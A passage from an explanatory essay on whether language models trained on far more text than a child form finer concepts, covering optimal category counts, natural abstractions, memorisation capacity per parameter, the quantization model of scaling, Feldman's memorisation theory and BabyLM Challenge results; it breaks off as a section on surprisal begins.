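A simple learner can sometimes benefit from a complex one. Dubova and colleagues cite work in which researchers trained a complex model and then compressed it into a simple one. The compressed models captured useful structure missed by simple models fitted directly to the data. If the same is true of concepts, people might be able to use a coarse version of a concept that only a learner with far more data could have found.

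### When more data stops adding categories

A larger data budget supports finer categories only while there is more structure to find. In the test with five true groups, Still and Bialek increased the data to fifty observations per bin, and the best number of categories stayed at five because a sixth would have divided objects that were alike.

Another test used points scattered around a ring, which have no true groups. The goal was to group horizontal positions by what they implied about a point's height. Below a few thousand points, the best number of categories grew roughly as N to the power 2/3, where N is the number of points, so eight times as many points supported about four times as many categories. The coin example has the same exponent, although that may be a coincidence. With more data, the best number of categories levelled off near 25 and stayed there up to 100,000 points.

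If the 2/3 rule held indefinitely for a word's uses, the model's 110,000 times as many encounters with the word would support about 2,300 times as many categories as the child could form. That extrapolation is risky, because the rule broke down on the ring after only a few thousand points.

The best number of categories levelled off at 25 partly because the ring is symmetric. Still and Bialek had divided the horizontal axis into 50 strips, and each strip on the left gives the same information about height as its mirror image on the right, so only 25 strips differed in a useful way. But they chose the number of strips, and with 500 strips and enough points, the best number might have kept rising, because positions around a ring vary continuously.

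Some subjects resemble the test with five groups. For instance, a million pages of ordinary English contain the same 26 letters as ten pages. Other subjects, such as shades of colour and degrees of tameness, are more like the test with the ring. A learner can always divide them further if it perceives enough detail and has a use for the finer categories.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes that an abstraction usually summarises the information about one part of the world that is relevant "far away", and that this summary can often be small. For example, an engineer who wants to know how hard a gas will push a piston needs the gas's pressure, but not the position of every molecule. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of cognitive architectures converge on approximately the same ones. If he is right,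 more data would often lead a model back to concepts that people already have.

*Natural Latents* (2025) develops the idea mathematically. A natural latent is a summary that accounts for everything different parts of the world reveal about each other, and that a learner could work out from more than one of those parts. If two people each watch a different half of the station's sparrows, the summary would include the species, because it explains why the two halves behave alike and either person could identify it. It would leave out one bird's missing feather, which only one person can see and which reveals nothing about the other half.

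The paper proves that these conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee that one agent can translate its concepts into another's. It applies the same reasoning to successive scientific theories. If an old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly, concepts that meet the conditions for those parts will still have a counterpart in a new theory that explains how the parts interact. A learner with more data could therefore add to people's concepts without making them obsolete. The agents would still have to work out which of their words correspond, and the guarantee covers only concepts that meet the conditions.

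But the hypothesis doesn't settle how fine the shared concepts would be. Both halves of the flock of station sparrows also gather when the bakery kiosk opens, so that habit belongs in the summary as much as the species does. A long-time observer and a first-time visitor could both find the same natural structure, and one could still form finer concepts than the other. The hypothesis gives some reason to expect that finer concepts can be learned, but little reason to expect that models lack them.

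The claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions is still a hypothesis. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of Wentworth's programme, separates it from the claim that a particular piece of mathematics describes those abstractions. The review proves several of the programme's theorems. These proofs help support the mathematical claim, but only evidence from actual learners can establish that different systems learn similar abstractions.

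Categories can also stop getting finer because they place demands on the learner. A network, such as a group of friends, can be divided into communities in many plausible ways. In *Representative community divisions of networks*, Kirkley and Newman (2021) wanted to sort a large sample of these divisions into a few clusters and describe each cluster by one typical member. One way to choose the number of clusters is to pick the number that gives the shortest description of the whole sample. But that number grows without limit as the sample grows, because the information needed to describe each typical member is spread over more and more divisions.

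Kirkley and Newman therefore added a fixed penalty for each cluster, and proved that the best number of clusters then stays the same as the sample grows. The user sets the size of the penalty. Kirkley and Newman chose theirs to keep the number of clusters small, because they thought a dozen or fewer would be most informative to a human reader.

The penalty from sampling noise shrinks as data accumulates. In the word example it is 72/N bits per encounter, so any real difference eventually justifies a separate category. A learner with limited storage also faces a penalty for each category that stays roughly fixed however much data it sees. If keeping a category always added 0.01 bits per encounter, a split that saved 0.005 bits would never be worthwhile, even after a million encounters had put the difference beyond doubt.

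## Whether data or memory is the limit in people and in models

Comparing a learner's storage with its data budget gives a rough indication of which limit it meets first. People appear to have more storage than they need. Joshua Rothman's *New Yorker* profile of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, which the journalist Scanlan annotated for Nieman Storyboard, puts the number of connections in the brain at a hundred trillion or more, or about a million for each of the hundred million words a child receives. Most of these connections are used for other things, such as seeing and walking, but even if only one in a thousand were available for language, there would be a thousand per word.

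Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, makes a similar comparison for experience in general. In a conversation that AIhub published, he treats each fixation of the eyes as one training example. People make perhaps 10 billion fixations in a lifetime, so a brain with 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons) has about 10,000 synapses per fixation. Hinton tried a similar ratio on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images with 60,000 training examples, using a network of roughly half a billion parameters, and he reports that it worked. A learner can apparently generalise even when it has far more storage than its data would fill.

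Language models have the opposite balance, with fewer connections and more data. In an interview with Scott Pelley, reproduced by Digital Scholarship, Hinton said the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections, a hundredth of the brain's total, yet held far more knowledge than a person. He thought this suggested they had a much better way of getting knowledge into their connections. But a chatbot is also trained on about 100,000 times as many words as a child has heard, so it could store more facts even if it learned less from each page.

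### How much people store

The number of connections is a poor guide to how much people remember. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated how much an English-speaking adult has learned about the language. For each kind of knowledge, they worked out how uncertain a complete beginner would be and subtracted the uncertainty an adult still has. Their best guess is 12.5 million bits, or about 1.5 megabytes.

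"Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition" assumes that an adult knows 40,000 words and idioms. Each takes about 10 bits for its sounds, 2 for how common it is and 300 for its meaning. Grammar adds only about 700 bits, an estimate based on 111 textbook sentences chosen to cover the main constructions of English.

Meaning makes up 96% of the total and is the hardest part to estimate. Mollica and Piantadosi represented each word's meaning as a small region in a 300-dimensional space, and used the distances between nouns in a lexical database to estimate that learning a word provides about one bit per dimension. Their upper bound uses two bits for each of 500 dimensions. Their lower bound assumes that children are born with all 40,000 concepts and only need to learn which word goes with which concept. The resulting totals range from 0.8 million to 41 million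 bits.

This method can't detect concepts finer than words, because it assumes that a word's meaning is about as broad as the gap to its neighbours. If a beekeeper can tell two moods of a hive apart but has no names for them, the method doesn't count that knowledge. Mollica and Piantadosi also left out several kinds of knowledge, including which words tend to follow which.

Mollica and Piantadosi's figure also doesn't show how much people could store. They cite Thomas Landauer's estimate, based on memory tests, that everything a person remembers amounts to about a billion bits. They also cite an upper bound of 10 trillion bits, based on the number of synapses in the cortex. The linguistic knowledge they counted would take up about 1% of Landauer's billion, so this doesn't suggest that people run out of room for words.

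### How much models store

Researchers can measure a model's storage more directly, because they control what it is trained on. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on strings of random tokens, each drawn from 2,048 equally likely possibilities. Each token therefore carried 11 bits of information, and a 64-token string carried 704. Since the tokens were random, a model could predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The better a model predicts a string, the fewer bits it takes to encode the string with the model's help, and Morris and colleagues counted the bits saved as memorised.

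They then trained each model on larger and larger sets of strings. The models memorised small sets completely, but as the sets grew, the total amount memorised levelled off. A model with 6.9 million parameters reached a ceiling of about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 strings. Across the models, the ceiling was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

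By this measure, a model with 70 billion parameters can store 252 billion bits, or 31.5 gigabytes. If its developers train it on 15 trillion tokens, it has about one bit of storage for every 60 tokens. Even if the text were compressed to one bit per token, it would need about 60 times the model's capacity. A child's hundred million words, at 11 bits per token, come to about 1.5 billion bits, less than 1% of what the model can store.

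The table compares this capacity with the estimates for people, using a hundred million words for a person and 11.25 trillion for the model.

| Estimate | Bits | Bits per word received |
|---|---|---|
| Person's linguistic knowledge (Mollica and Piantadosi) | 12.5 million | 0.125 |
| Everything a person remembers (Landauer) | 1 billion | 10 |
| Upper bound from synapses in the cortex | 10 trillion | 100,000 |
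| Capacity of a 70-billion-parameter model | 252 billion | 0.022 |

The model's figure is extrapolated from experiments with random strings. The largest model in those experiments had about 20 million parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter model is some 3,500 times larger. Other measurements are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter from experiments with made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues with random labels and got about 0.8 bits per parameter for its own family of models.

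The true figure can't be much higher, because a parameter in the common 16-bit format cannot hold more than 16 bits. Even at that unreachable maximum, the 70-billion-parameter model could store only 0.075 bits per training token, so it has to leave out nearly all the detail of its training text, however well it learns.

### What happens when the data no longer fits

Morris and colleagues repeated their experiments on web text after removing duplicate passages. Ordinary text has patterns, so a model can predict a passage well without having memorised it. For example, a model that correctly completes a sum may have done the arithmetic. Morris and colleagues therefore compared each model with a larger reference model trained on much more text, and counted a passage as memorised only to the extent that the smaller model predicted it better than the reference did.

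When the training set was small, the models mostly memorised individual passages. Once the set exceeded a model's capacity, the model retained less about each passage and got better at predicting new text. Near the point where the amount of data matched the model's capacity, its error on new text rose before falling again, another case of double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store passages one by one has to share information between them, and so generalises.

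They also gave the models the first 32 tokens of a training passage and checked whether the models could reproduce the rest. Models trained on very small datasets always could, while those trained on large ones succeeded about as often as they did with passages they had never seen.

So a learner with abundant data can still face pressure to abstract, and in these experiments the abundance caused that pressure. But the experiments used small models and short passages without duplicates. A large model can still store a passage word for word if it appears often enough in the training text to be worth the space.

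### Which knowledge the limits cut off

If a model can't keep everything, it matters what it drops. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that what a network learns comes in separate pieces called quanta, which might be facts or skills, such as continuing a numbered list. A finer concept could also be a quantum if it improves predictions. Some quanta help far more often than others, and in this theory a network learns them roughly in order of how often they help.

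Suppose the quantum ranked k-th in usefulness helps with a share of predictions proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive constant. If each quantum takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters has room for about N/C of them. If the network also needs a minimum number of relevant examples to learn each quantum, the number it can learn from D examples is proportional to D^(1/(α+1)). The network learns quanta in order of usefulness up to the smaller of these two numbers, so it misses the rarest ones.

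Michaud and colleagues estimated from the Pythia family of language models that α is about 0.083. On that estimate, 112,500 times as much data (the ratio of Llama 3's text to a child's) would support about 46,000 times as many quanta, but the network would need proportionally more parameters to hold them. If developers increased only the data, the model would soon have no room for what the extra examples could teach it.

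They first tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. As they increased the amount of data or the size of the network, the network learned more subtasks, roughly from the most common to the rarest. Each subtask had a fairly definite amount of data or number of parameters below which the network failed to learn it.

The evidence from language is less clear. The Pythia models were all trained on about 300 billion tokens, but the larger ones generally predicted new text better, so data can't have been the only limit on the smaller ones. The smaller models may have lacked capacity, or they may have learned less from each example. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks learn more efficiently, an effect their theory leaves out.

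Michaud and colleagues also looked for quanta in the smallest Pythia model by sorting 10,000 of its correct predictions into groups that seemed to rely on the same parts of the network. Group size fell with rank at about the rate the theory predicts (the measured exponent was −1.24 and the predicted one −1.08), but the measurement was uncertain by at least 0.2. For most tokens, predictions improved gradually over several model sizes instead of jumping at one. The theory can explain this if most predictions use many quanta, but it may be simpler to suppose that learning has no separate pieces. Michaud and colleagues say that discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption.

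*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory can accurately predict how performance improves with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how fast it improves with training steps. The theory therefore predicts the effects of the memory limit better than the effects of longer training.

### When one example is enough

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that a learner often does best to memorise examples unlike anything else it has seen, whereas the quantum theory suggests that a network should ignore anything it has seen only once. Suppose a classifier learns from 50,000 labelled photographs, and just one shows a kiwi. Nothing else in the set looks much like it, so the classifier can't work out from the other photographs that it is a bird. Remembering this photograph will help with future kiwis if they appear in about one photograph in 50,000,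 but is nearly useless if the true rate is one in 50 million. The classifier can't tell which rate is right from a single photograph, so to minimise its overall error it should memorise both the useful one-off examples and the useless ones.

In Feldman's numerical example, the data set has 50,000 examples of items whose frequencies vary widely, and about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. With ten possible labels, the best possible learner has an error rate of about 15%, and a learner that did not memorise these one-of-a-kind examples would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

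This appears to conflict with the data limit, under which a few examples seldom justify a new category, but the two cases differ in how noisy the examples are. A sparrow that takes a crumb today might refuse one tomorrow, so one sighting is weak evidence of how tame its population is. But a kiwi is always a bird, and in Feldman's basic model one correct label is enough to classify every kiwi. When some labels are wrong, memorising a lone example still helps as long as its label is more likely to be right than any other.

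Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later tested the theory on image classifiers. When they removed memorised examples from the training set, accuracy fell significantly. They also found many pairs of similar, unusual images, one in the training set and one in the test set, where the classifier's success on the test image depended on having trained on the other. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) treats such experiments as evidence for the theory, but says it is unclear how far the result extends to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

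A large language model doesn't have the capacity to follow Feldman's advice everywhere. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and a hundred passes through the data. Feldman's theory predicts that a learner that can't memorise enough does worst on rare groups, and he uses this to explain why compressing a model harms its accuracy on those groups most. He points out that these groups need not match human categories, because they depend on how the learner represents its data. A model could therefore make only coarse distinctions among some rare things, in ways people would find hard to anticipate.

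### Subtle differences and arbitrary details

Shortages of data and memory can remove different distinctions. A learner with too little data misses those that are hard to detect, while one with too little memory drops those that help too little to justify the space they take up.

Suppose sparrows take crumbs 52% of the time at the station and 50% of the time in the park. An observer would have to watch about 5,000 birds in each place before the difference was twice its standard error, but could then record it in about a dozen bits. If one of the sparrows wears a ring with a seven-digit number, the observer can read the number in one good look, but storing it takes 23 bits and helps only if the same bird comes back.

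A child could memorise the ring number but would never discover the difference in tameness. A language model with thousands of birdwatchers' records might do the reverse. The difference in tameness would slightly improve its predictions about every bird in the records, whereas the ring number might appear only once. Seven digits take up perhaps three tokens, so the number's equal share of the 70-billion-parameter model's storage would be 0.05 bits, far less than the 23 it needs. (A model doesn't divide its storage equally, but every bit it spends on a ring number is one it can't spend on something more useful.)

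Models could have finer concepts than people even if memory limits them severely. These concepts would most likely capture faint regularities that hold across a great many cases, because such regularities take a lot of data to detect but little memory to store. Models would tend to be coarser than people about particulars, such as which of the neighbour's two dogs bites. A model might well compress its categories more than people do, as some comparisons have found, and still make a few distinctions that nobody has noticed.

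A faint regularity that takes few bits to store should also be easy to teach, provided someone can put it into words. A birdwatcher can learn from one sentence that station sparrows are two percentage points more likely to take a crumb, while learning it by observation would have taken her 10,000 sightings. Teaching can make up for a shortage of data, but it helps much less when a learner is short of memory, because the learner still has to store what it is taught.

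### Forgetting, attention and working memory

The case for a data limit in people rests on their having plenty of long-term storage, but short-term memory matters too. *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning* describes how quickly people lose what they hear. Speakers produce five or six syllables a second, while a listener's memory of the raw sound fades in under a tenth of a second. People can hold only about four to seven unrelated items in sequence. To keep up, listeners have to recode sounds into words, and words into the gist of what the speaker means, before the next words overwrite them. This recoding is also a form of abstraction, and it discards detail before it can be stored in long-term memory.

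Even with a hundred trillion synapses, a person can't learn a connection they never notice. If a birdwatcher has forgotten the morning's weather by the time she counts sparrows in the evening, she can't learn that the weather affects the count, however many days she watches. *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing* makes the related point that a learner who struggles to learn connections between distant elements of language will tend to favour languages with few of them. Limited attention has a similar effect, since someone who never looks at a bird's legs gets no data on rings, even if thousands of ringed birds pass by.

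Mollica and Piantadosi also have some evidence of coarse human knowledge that a shortage of data can't easily explain. They asked 251 people which of two words was more common. The participants were right 76.6% of the time, about what they would achieve by sorting all words into four levels of frequency. Accuracy differed relatively little between rarer and more common words. If the problem were too few examples, people should have been much more precise about the common words, which they had met far more often. People may have no use for finer judgements, or they may not keep a good enough count.

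These limits weaken the claim that people's concepts are coarse because they receive too little language. If a distinction demands more working memory or attention than a person has, that person could hear ten thousand times as many words and still miss it. A model that can relate words thousands of tokens apart might find it, but partly because of its architecture as well as its training data.

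## What models learn from a child-sized amount of text

Researchers can't expose a child to a trillion words, so they compare models with children by training a model on a hundred million. If the model lacks an ability that most thirteen-year-olds have, something other than the amount of language children receive must explain it, such as a better way of learning or the things they see and touch. If the model has the ability, learning it doesn't require trillions of words.

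### The BabyLM Challenge

The BabyLM Challenge, the competition behind the hundred-million-word figure, has run experiments of this kind every year since 2023. The main English track, Strict, allows 100 million words, and Strict-Small allows 10 million. Entrants can use any architecture and replace the official corpus with their own text if it fits within the word limit.

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) lists the sources of the official 100-million-word corpus. The largest is CHILDES, an archive of recorded conversations with young children, with 29 million words. Another 26 million come from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles, 15 million from the Simple English Wikipedia and 9 million from other dialogue. A little over half the corpus is therefore speech, or text written to sound like speech.

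In the first two years, entrants could train on their text as many times as they liked. In 2025 the organisers capped the total number of words a model could see, counting repeats, at 1 billion for the Strict track and 100 million for Strict-Small, which allows ten passes through a full-sized corpus. They thought it implausible that a child would hear the same text dozens or hundreds of times. Extra passes had also raised scores in 2024, which favoured teams with more computing power.

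Many of the tests present two sentences and check which one the model gives the higher probability, so random guessing scores 50%. BLiMP tests grammar with 67 sets of a thousand pairs, such as "the sparrows are hungry" and "the sparrows is hungry". COMPS tests whether a model connects concepts with their properties and applies those properties to new members. For example, given that a dax is a sparrow, the model should give a higher probability to "a dax has feathers" than to "a dax has scales". EWoK tests basic world knowledge by having the model pick the statement that fits a described situation.

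Entrants also train their models further on seven standard language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Since 2025 the evaluation has also measured how humanlike the models are, including whether they learn words in the same order as children and how well they predict reading times. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the tests for the 2026 round, which added questions about everyday physical tasks.

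### What won and what failed

The 2023 winner, ELC-BERT, changed the connections between layers, so that each layer receives a weighted mixture of all the earlier layers' outputs. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, give its BLiMP scores as 80% with 10 million words and 85% with 100 million. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, learned both by predicting the next word and by filling in hidden words from the text on either side. It scored 86% with 100 million words. (For the 10-million-word version, Bazin and colleagues give 81% in their text and 71% in their table.)

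Later scores have been lower, probably in part because of the cap on repetition. A GPT-BERT model trained within the cap scored 79.3%. But the 2024 winner had also used different text, only a third of it from the BabyLM corpus, so its 86% can't be attributed to repetition alone.

The organisers used GPT-BERT as a baseline in 2025, and no entry in the Strict track beat it. The winner for task performance, Simple Diffusion, averaged 58.4 across the tasks, compared with 63.0 for the best version of GPT-BERT. In Strict-Small, AMLM-Hard-Decay scored 58.3, slightly above the best baseline's 57.3. Its training mostly hid the words it was still predicting badly, so less of the training went to easy ones.

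The most popular idea was curriculum learning, which orders the training text, usually from simple to complex. It was mostly a disappointment. Entrants tried ordering text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary and depth of grammatical structure, without consistent gains. Orders based on the model's own state did better. For instance, one team concentrated on passages where the model's predictions were most uncertain, and another on those that most influenced its predictions. According to Charpentier and colleagues, the gains came from grouping similar passages together, and it mattered little whether the easy ones came first. They report one partial exception, in which models with fewer than 200 million parameters benefited from training on simplified text before the original.

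Machine-written and simplified text tended to help when entrants mixed it with natural text, and to hurt when it made up most of the corpus. Small choices also mattered a good deal. One team split words into meaningful parts instead of the usual tokens, and reported improvements of about 20% on EWoK and 40% on an object-tracking test.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, report the public Strict-Small leaderboard for the 2026 round as of 8 September. Their own entry, developed by an automated research system called Qiushi Engine, was first with an overall score of 42.25, and the best entry from another team had 41.80. The overall score averages nine measures on different scales, and a high place on the leaderboard is not an award. BLiMP scores among the ten entries they compare ranged from 67% to 73%. For the Strict track, *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026)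 gives 80.75% as the best English BLiMP score posted by 6 May.

These advances are modest. A model from 2021 had already scored 73% on BLiMP with 10 million words, though without the cap on repetition. There may be little left to gain on this test from such a small corpus, or the recent entries may have improved abilities that the test doesn't measure.

### What a hundred million words are enough for

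The 2021 figure comes from *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, in which Zhang and colleagues tested models trained on Wikipedia and self-published books. Bazin and colleagues list the BLiMP scores as 59% for 1 million words, 73% for 10 million and 80% for 100 million. The first tenfold increase in data added 14 points and the second only 7. For grammar, at least, most of the learning took relatively little text, and billions of words seemed unnecessary.

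*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026) gives more recent scores for several abilities. The table shows the paper's best model at each data budget.

| Ability tested | Chance | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical contrasts (BLiMP) | 50% | 72.2% | 80.7% |
| Properties of concepts (COMPS) | 50% | 53.3% | 60.3% |
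| World knowledge (EWoK) | 50% | 52.0% | 55.0% |

Grammar is the easiest of the three to learn from little text. Individual people agree with BLiMP's answers about 90% of the time, so the model trained on 100 million words is within ten points of a typical person. Charpentier and colleagues found that some models trained on 100 million words were comparable on BLiMP to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Any benefit the Llama model got from training on far more text hardly shows up in its BLiMP score.

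The results are different for knowledge of concepts. A model that knew the answers to a fifth of the COMPS questions and guessed the rest would score 60%. On EWoK, a model that knew a tenth of the answers and guessed the rest would score 55%.

If each tenfold increase in data kept adding as many points as the one in the table, a model would reach 90% on BLiMP with a little over a billion words, but would need nearly two trillion to reach 90% on COMPS. Two models are a poor basis for a forecast, and the one trained on more data also had about 15 times as many parameters. Still, the scores suggest that a model needs much of its training data to learn about things, and comparatively little to learn grammar.

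Storage doesn't seem to explain the low COMPS scores. Gülbahar and colleagues trained ordinary transformers (the standard design for language models) with 13 million to 1.2 billion parameters. BLiMP scores soon levelled off as the models grew, but COMPS scores kept rising over much of the range when the models were trained on 50 or 100 million words. The team suggests that COMPS depends more on memorised associations, which larger models have more room to store.

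But the largest model had more than enough capacity to store its training text. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, it could store over 4 billion bits, and the text was roughly 130 million tokens, or under 2 billion bits even without compression. It still scored only 60.7% on COMPS. Too little memory may have held back the smaller models, but the largest lacked either enough data or the ability to use it well.

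Models at this scale are also poor at learning from examples in a prompt. A large language model can often read three questions with their answers and answer a fourth in the same style, without further training. The 2025 organisers hoped to use this ability to replace their slow tests that require further training, but found that it did not develop robustly from so little text. They cite earlier work in which induction heads developed only after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Induction heads are parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

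These models also struggle to understand what speakers leave unsaid. In one 2025 test of conversational rules, such as being truthful and giving the right amount of information, models trained on 100 million words did better than those trained on 10 million, but all did worse than children. The models had the most trouble judging whether a speaker had said enough.

Even within grammar, models learn some distinctions much later than others. The 2025 challenge tested models on the past tense of invented verbs, such as "veed", and compared their preferences with people's. The scores stayed flat for the first 10 to 50 million words, then began to rise. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that the models may have been moving from memorising verbs, or applying one rule too widely, to real generalisation. A learning curve averaged over many kinds of sentence would hide a late start like this.

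### Is children's speech better training data?

Children might need less language because the language they get is better suited to learning. If that were the explanation, a model trained on the same speech should do much better than one trained on an equal amount of other text.

The results so far are mixed. Two copies of the small language model GPT-2, one trained on 4.3 million words from CHILDES and the other on the same amount of Wikipedia, each scored 61% on BLiMP. They also tied on Zorro, a similar test that uses only words young children often hear and so might have favored the CHILDES model. Feng and colleagues report that an earlier study, *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (Feng, Goodman and Frank, 2024), suggested that child-directed speech alone might be less informative than the BabyLM mixture but did not establish why.

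PoSH-Bench, a 2026 test of constructions that linguists often discuss when debating innate grammar, provides the clearest result in favour of child-oriented text. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words of mostly spoken, child-oriented text scored 65%, compared with 49% for one trained on Wikipedia. With 50 million words, the scores were 69% and 57%. Wikipedia contains few questions, so the model trained on it may simply have seen too few relevant examples.

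The March 2026 study by Feng and colleagues also tested concepts. A model trained on the speech of all 20 families scored 50.5% on COMPS, barely above chance. Its judgements of which words are similar in meaning correlated with people's at 0.15, up from an average of 0.05 for models trained on a single family's speech. The model therefore learned only a little about meaning from the extra speech.

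Feng and colleagues also compared mixtures of speech from different numbers of families, keeping the total at about 725,000 tokens. One version of GPT-2 scored 58.1% on grammar with one family, 59.6% with two and 56.6% with all 20. Repeated runs of the same experiment varied by about as much, so adding families made no consistent difference. Models trained on speech with more varied grammatical patterns and stronger associations between neighbouring words tended to do better. But the amount of speech also strongly predicted performance, and with so few families it is hard to separate its effect from that of these features.

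The models gained more on meaning and world knowledge from dialogues written by GPT-4 than from the families' speech. As the amount of dialogue increased from 10 to 200 million tokens, scores for grammar, concepts, word similarity and world knowledge all rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

These results make it unlikely that the wording of adults' speech alone explains why children need so little of it. They don't rule out that children also benefit from their surroundings. A child who hears "look, it's got a worm" can see which bird has the worm, while a model gets only the five words.

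### Doubts about comparing models with children

Bazin and colleagues question how much we can learn about children from these experiments. They cite evidence that children understand grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. A Strict model may train on 100 million words and go through them ten times. Researchers also don't agree on what a realistic corpus contains. In the studies Bazin and colleagues review, the share of transcribed speech in the training text ranges from none to all, and the 2025 winner in the 10-million-word category trained on no child-directed speech.

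They also report doubts about the tests. People can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without seeing a correct version beside it, so a model that only has to choose between two sentences may have an easier task. The comparison with human scores is rough too, because each person judged 335 pairs while a model judges all 67,000.

Models do worst when a test separates two rules that usually give the same result. To turn "the bird that can sing is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves "is", the main clause's auxiliary verb, to the front. A learner might instead have learned to move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, which would give "can the bird that sing is hungry?" Both rules work for simple sentences like "the bird is hungry".

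In one study, researchers trained models on CHILDES, gave them practice on sentences where both rules produced the same question, and then tested them on sentences where the rules produced different questions. A transformer followed the correct rule 26% of the time, and an older kind of network 15%.

Bazin and colleagues conclude that current models have not shown that grammar can be learned without innate, language-specific biases, though they add that this doesn't prove such biases necessary. The result shows that a model can generalise differently from people without making finer distinctions. The practice sentences fit both rules, as would a million more of the same kind, so the model's built-in preferences determined which rule it adopted.

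### Getting more out of the same text

When the amount of text is fixed, developers can still train a larger model or go through the text more times. Both eventually cause overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training text and gets worse on new text. Gülbahar and colleagues saw this at their smallest data budgets, where larger models predicted the training text better but scored worse on some of the tests. Going through the text more than the usual ten times also lowered scores.

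They address this by giving a model more computation without adding parameters. A standard transformer passes each token through a stack of layers with separate weights. Their recursive version passes it through the same layer repeatedly, 16 times in the small model and 24 in the larger ones. They also shrank the table that stores a list of numbers for each token, because it can account for a large share of a small model's parameters.

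Trained on 10 million words, the recursive model averaged 45.8% on BLiMP, COMPS and a test of guessing a passage's last word, while the best standard model averaged 45.1%. Trained on 100 million words, the recursive model averaged 63.9% with a third as many parameters as the standard model, which averaged 63.5%. A smaller recursive model, with a tenth of the parameters, also beat the standard model on BLiMP but did worse on COMPS.

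Going from 10 to 100 million words raised the standard model's average score by about 18 points. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of the data, the recursive design's gain at 10 million words was modest, equivalent to training on roughly 10% more text.

Another approach keeps the model large and controls overfitting directly. *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, by Kim and colleagues, applies much stronger weight decay than usual, so training continually pulls the model's parameters towards zero, and they stay large only if that clearly helps the model fit the data. It then combines the predictions of several separately trained models. This reduces the effect of any one model's accidental mistakes, because the others are unlikely to have made the same ones.

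Feedback can also help a model learn more from a small amount of text. In the winning entry to the 2025 interaction track, a small model wrote stories and a Llama model scored them for readability, coherence and creativity. Charpentier and colleagues report that with fewer than a million tokens of interaction, the small model improved about as much as a model trained on 100 million tokens, especially at keeping stories coherent. The Llama model, however, had already learned what makes a story coherent by training on trillions of tokens.

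### Competence and granularity

One learner can get more information than another from less text. ELC-BERT scored 80% on BLiMP with 10 million words, while GPT-2 scored 75% with 100 million. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two models learned from different text and ELC-BERT could repeat its text without limit. But on this test, a better method more than made up for having a tenth of the data.

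An efficient learner might therefore draw fine distinctions from a small amount of data. But no method can recover a difference that has left no trace in what the learner has read, heard or seen.

People seem to learn far more from each word than current models do, which reduces the models' advantage from having more data. A three-year-old can copy a simple pattern after seeing it once or twice, and at the average rate recorded in Denver, she has heard about 13 million words by that age. If induction heads are the equivalent in a model and take at least 2.5 billion tokens to form, the model needs about 140 times as many words. Dividing Llama 3's 112,500-fold data advantage over a child in early adolescence by 140 would leave an effective advantage of about 800-fold. One ability is a weak basis for this calculation, and the factor for learning concepts could be much larger or smaller.

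The BabyLM tests can't settle the question, because they measure a model's competence and rarely how fine its concepts are. BLiMP includes only sentence pairs on which people strongly agree about the answer, so it can show whether a model draws a distinction that people draw, but not whether it draws others. On the word-similarity test, a model could even score lower for drawing a finer distinction, for example if it had good reason to treat two kinds of sparrow as very different but people thought them nearly the same.

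The tests also tend to leave out the rare cases where a shortage of data should matter most. Feng and colleagues removed every question containing a word absent from the families' speech, and the BabyLM organisers excluded tasks that a model could not reasonably learn from their corpus. Both choices make the comparison fairer, but they exclude many concepts that only a learner with more data could have.

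A test of granularity would need questions about increasingly similar things. It might start by asking which properties belong to a sparrow and which to a salmon, then compare a sparrow with a wren, and then a house sparrow with a tree sparrow. Researchers could train the same model on 10 million, 100 million and a billion words and find how similar the pairs must be before each version does no better than chance. If versions trained on more data could distinguish closer pairs, that would be direct evidence that more data makes a model's concepts finer. An overall score of 60% on COMPS could come from a model that does well on distant pairs and badly on close ones, or from one that has learned scattered facts about both.

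## How model predictions depart from human readers and brains as data grows

A language model gives a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

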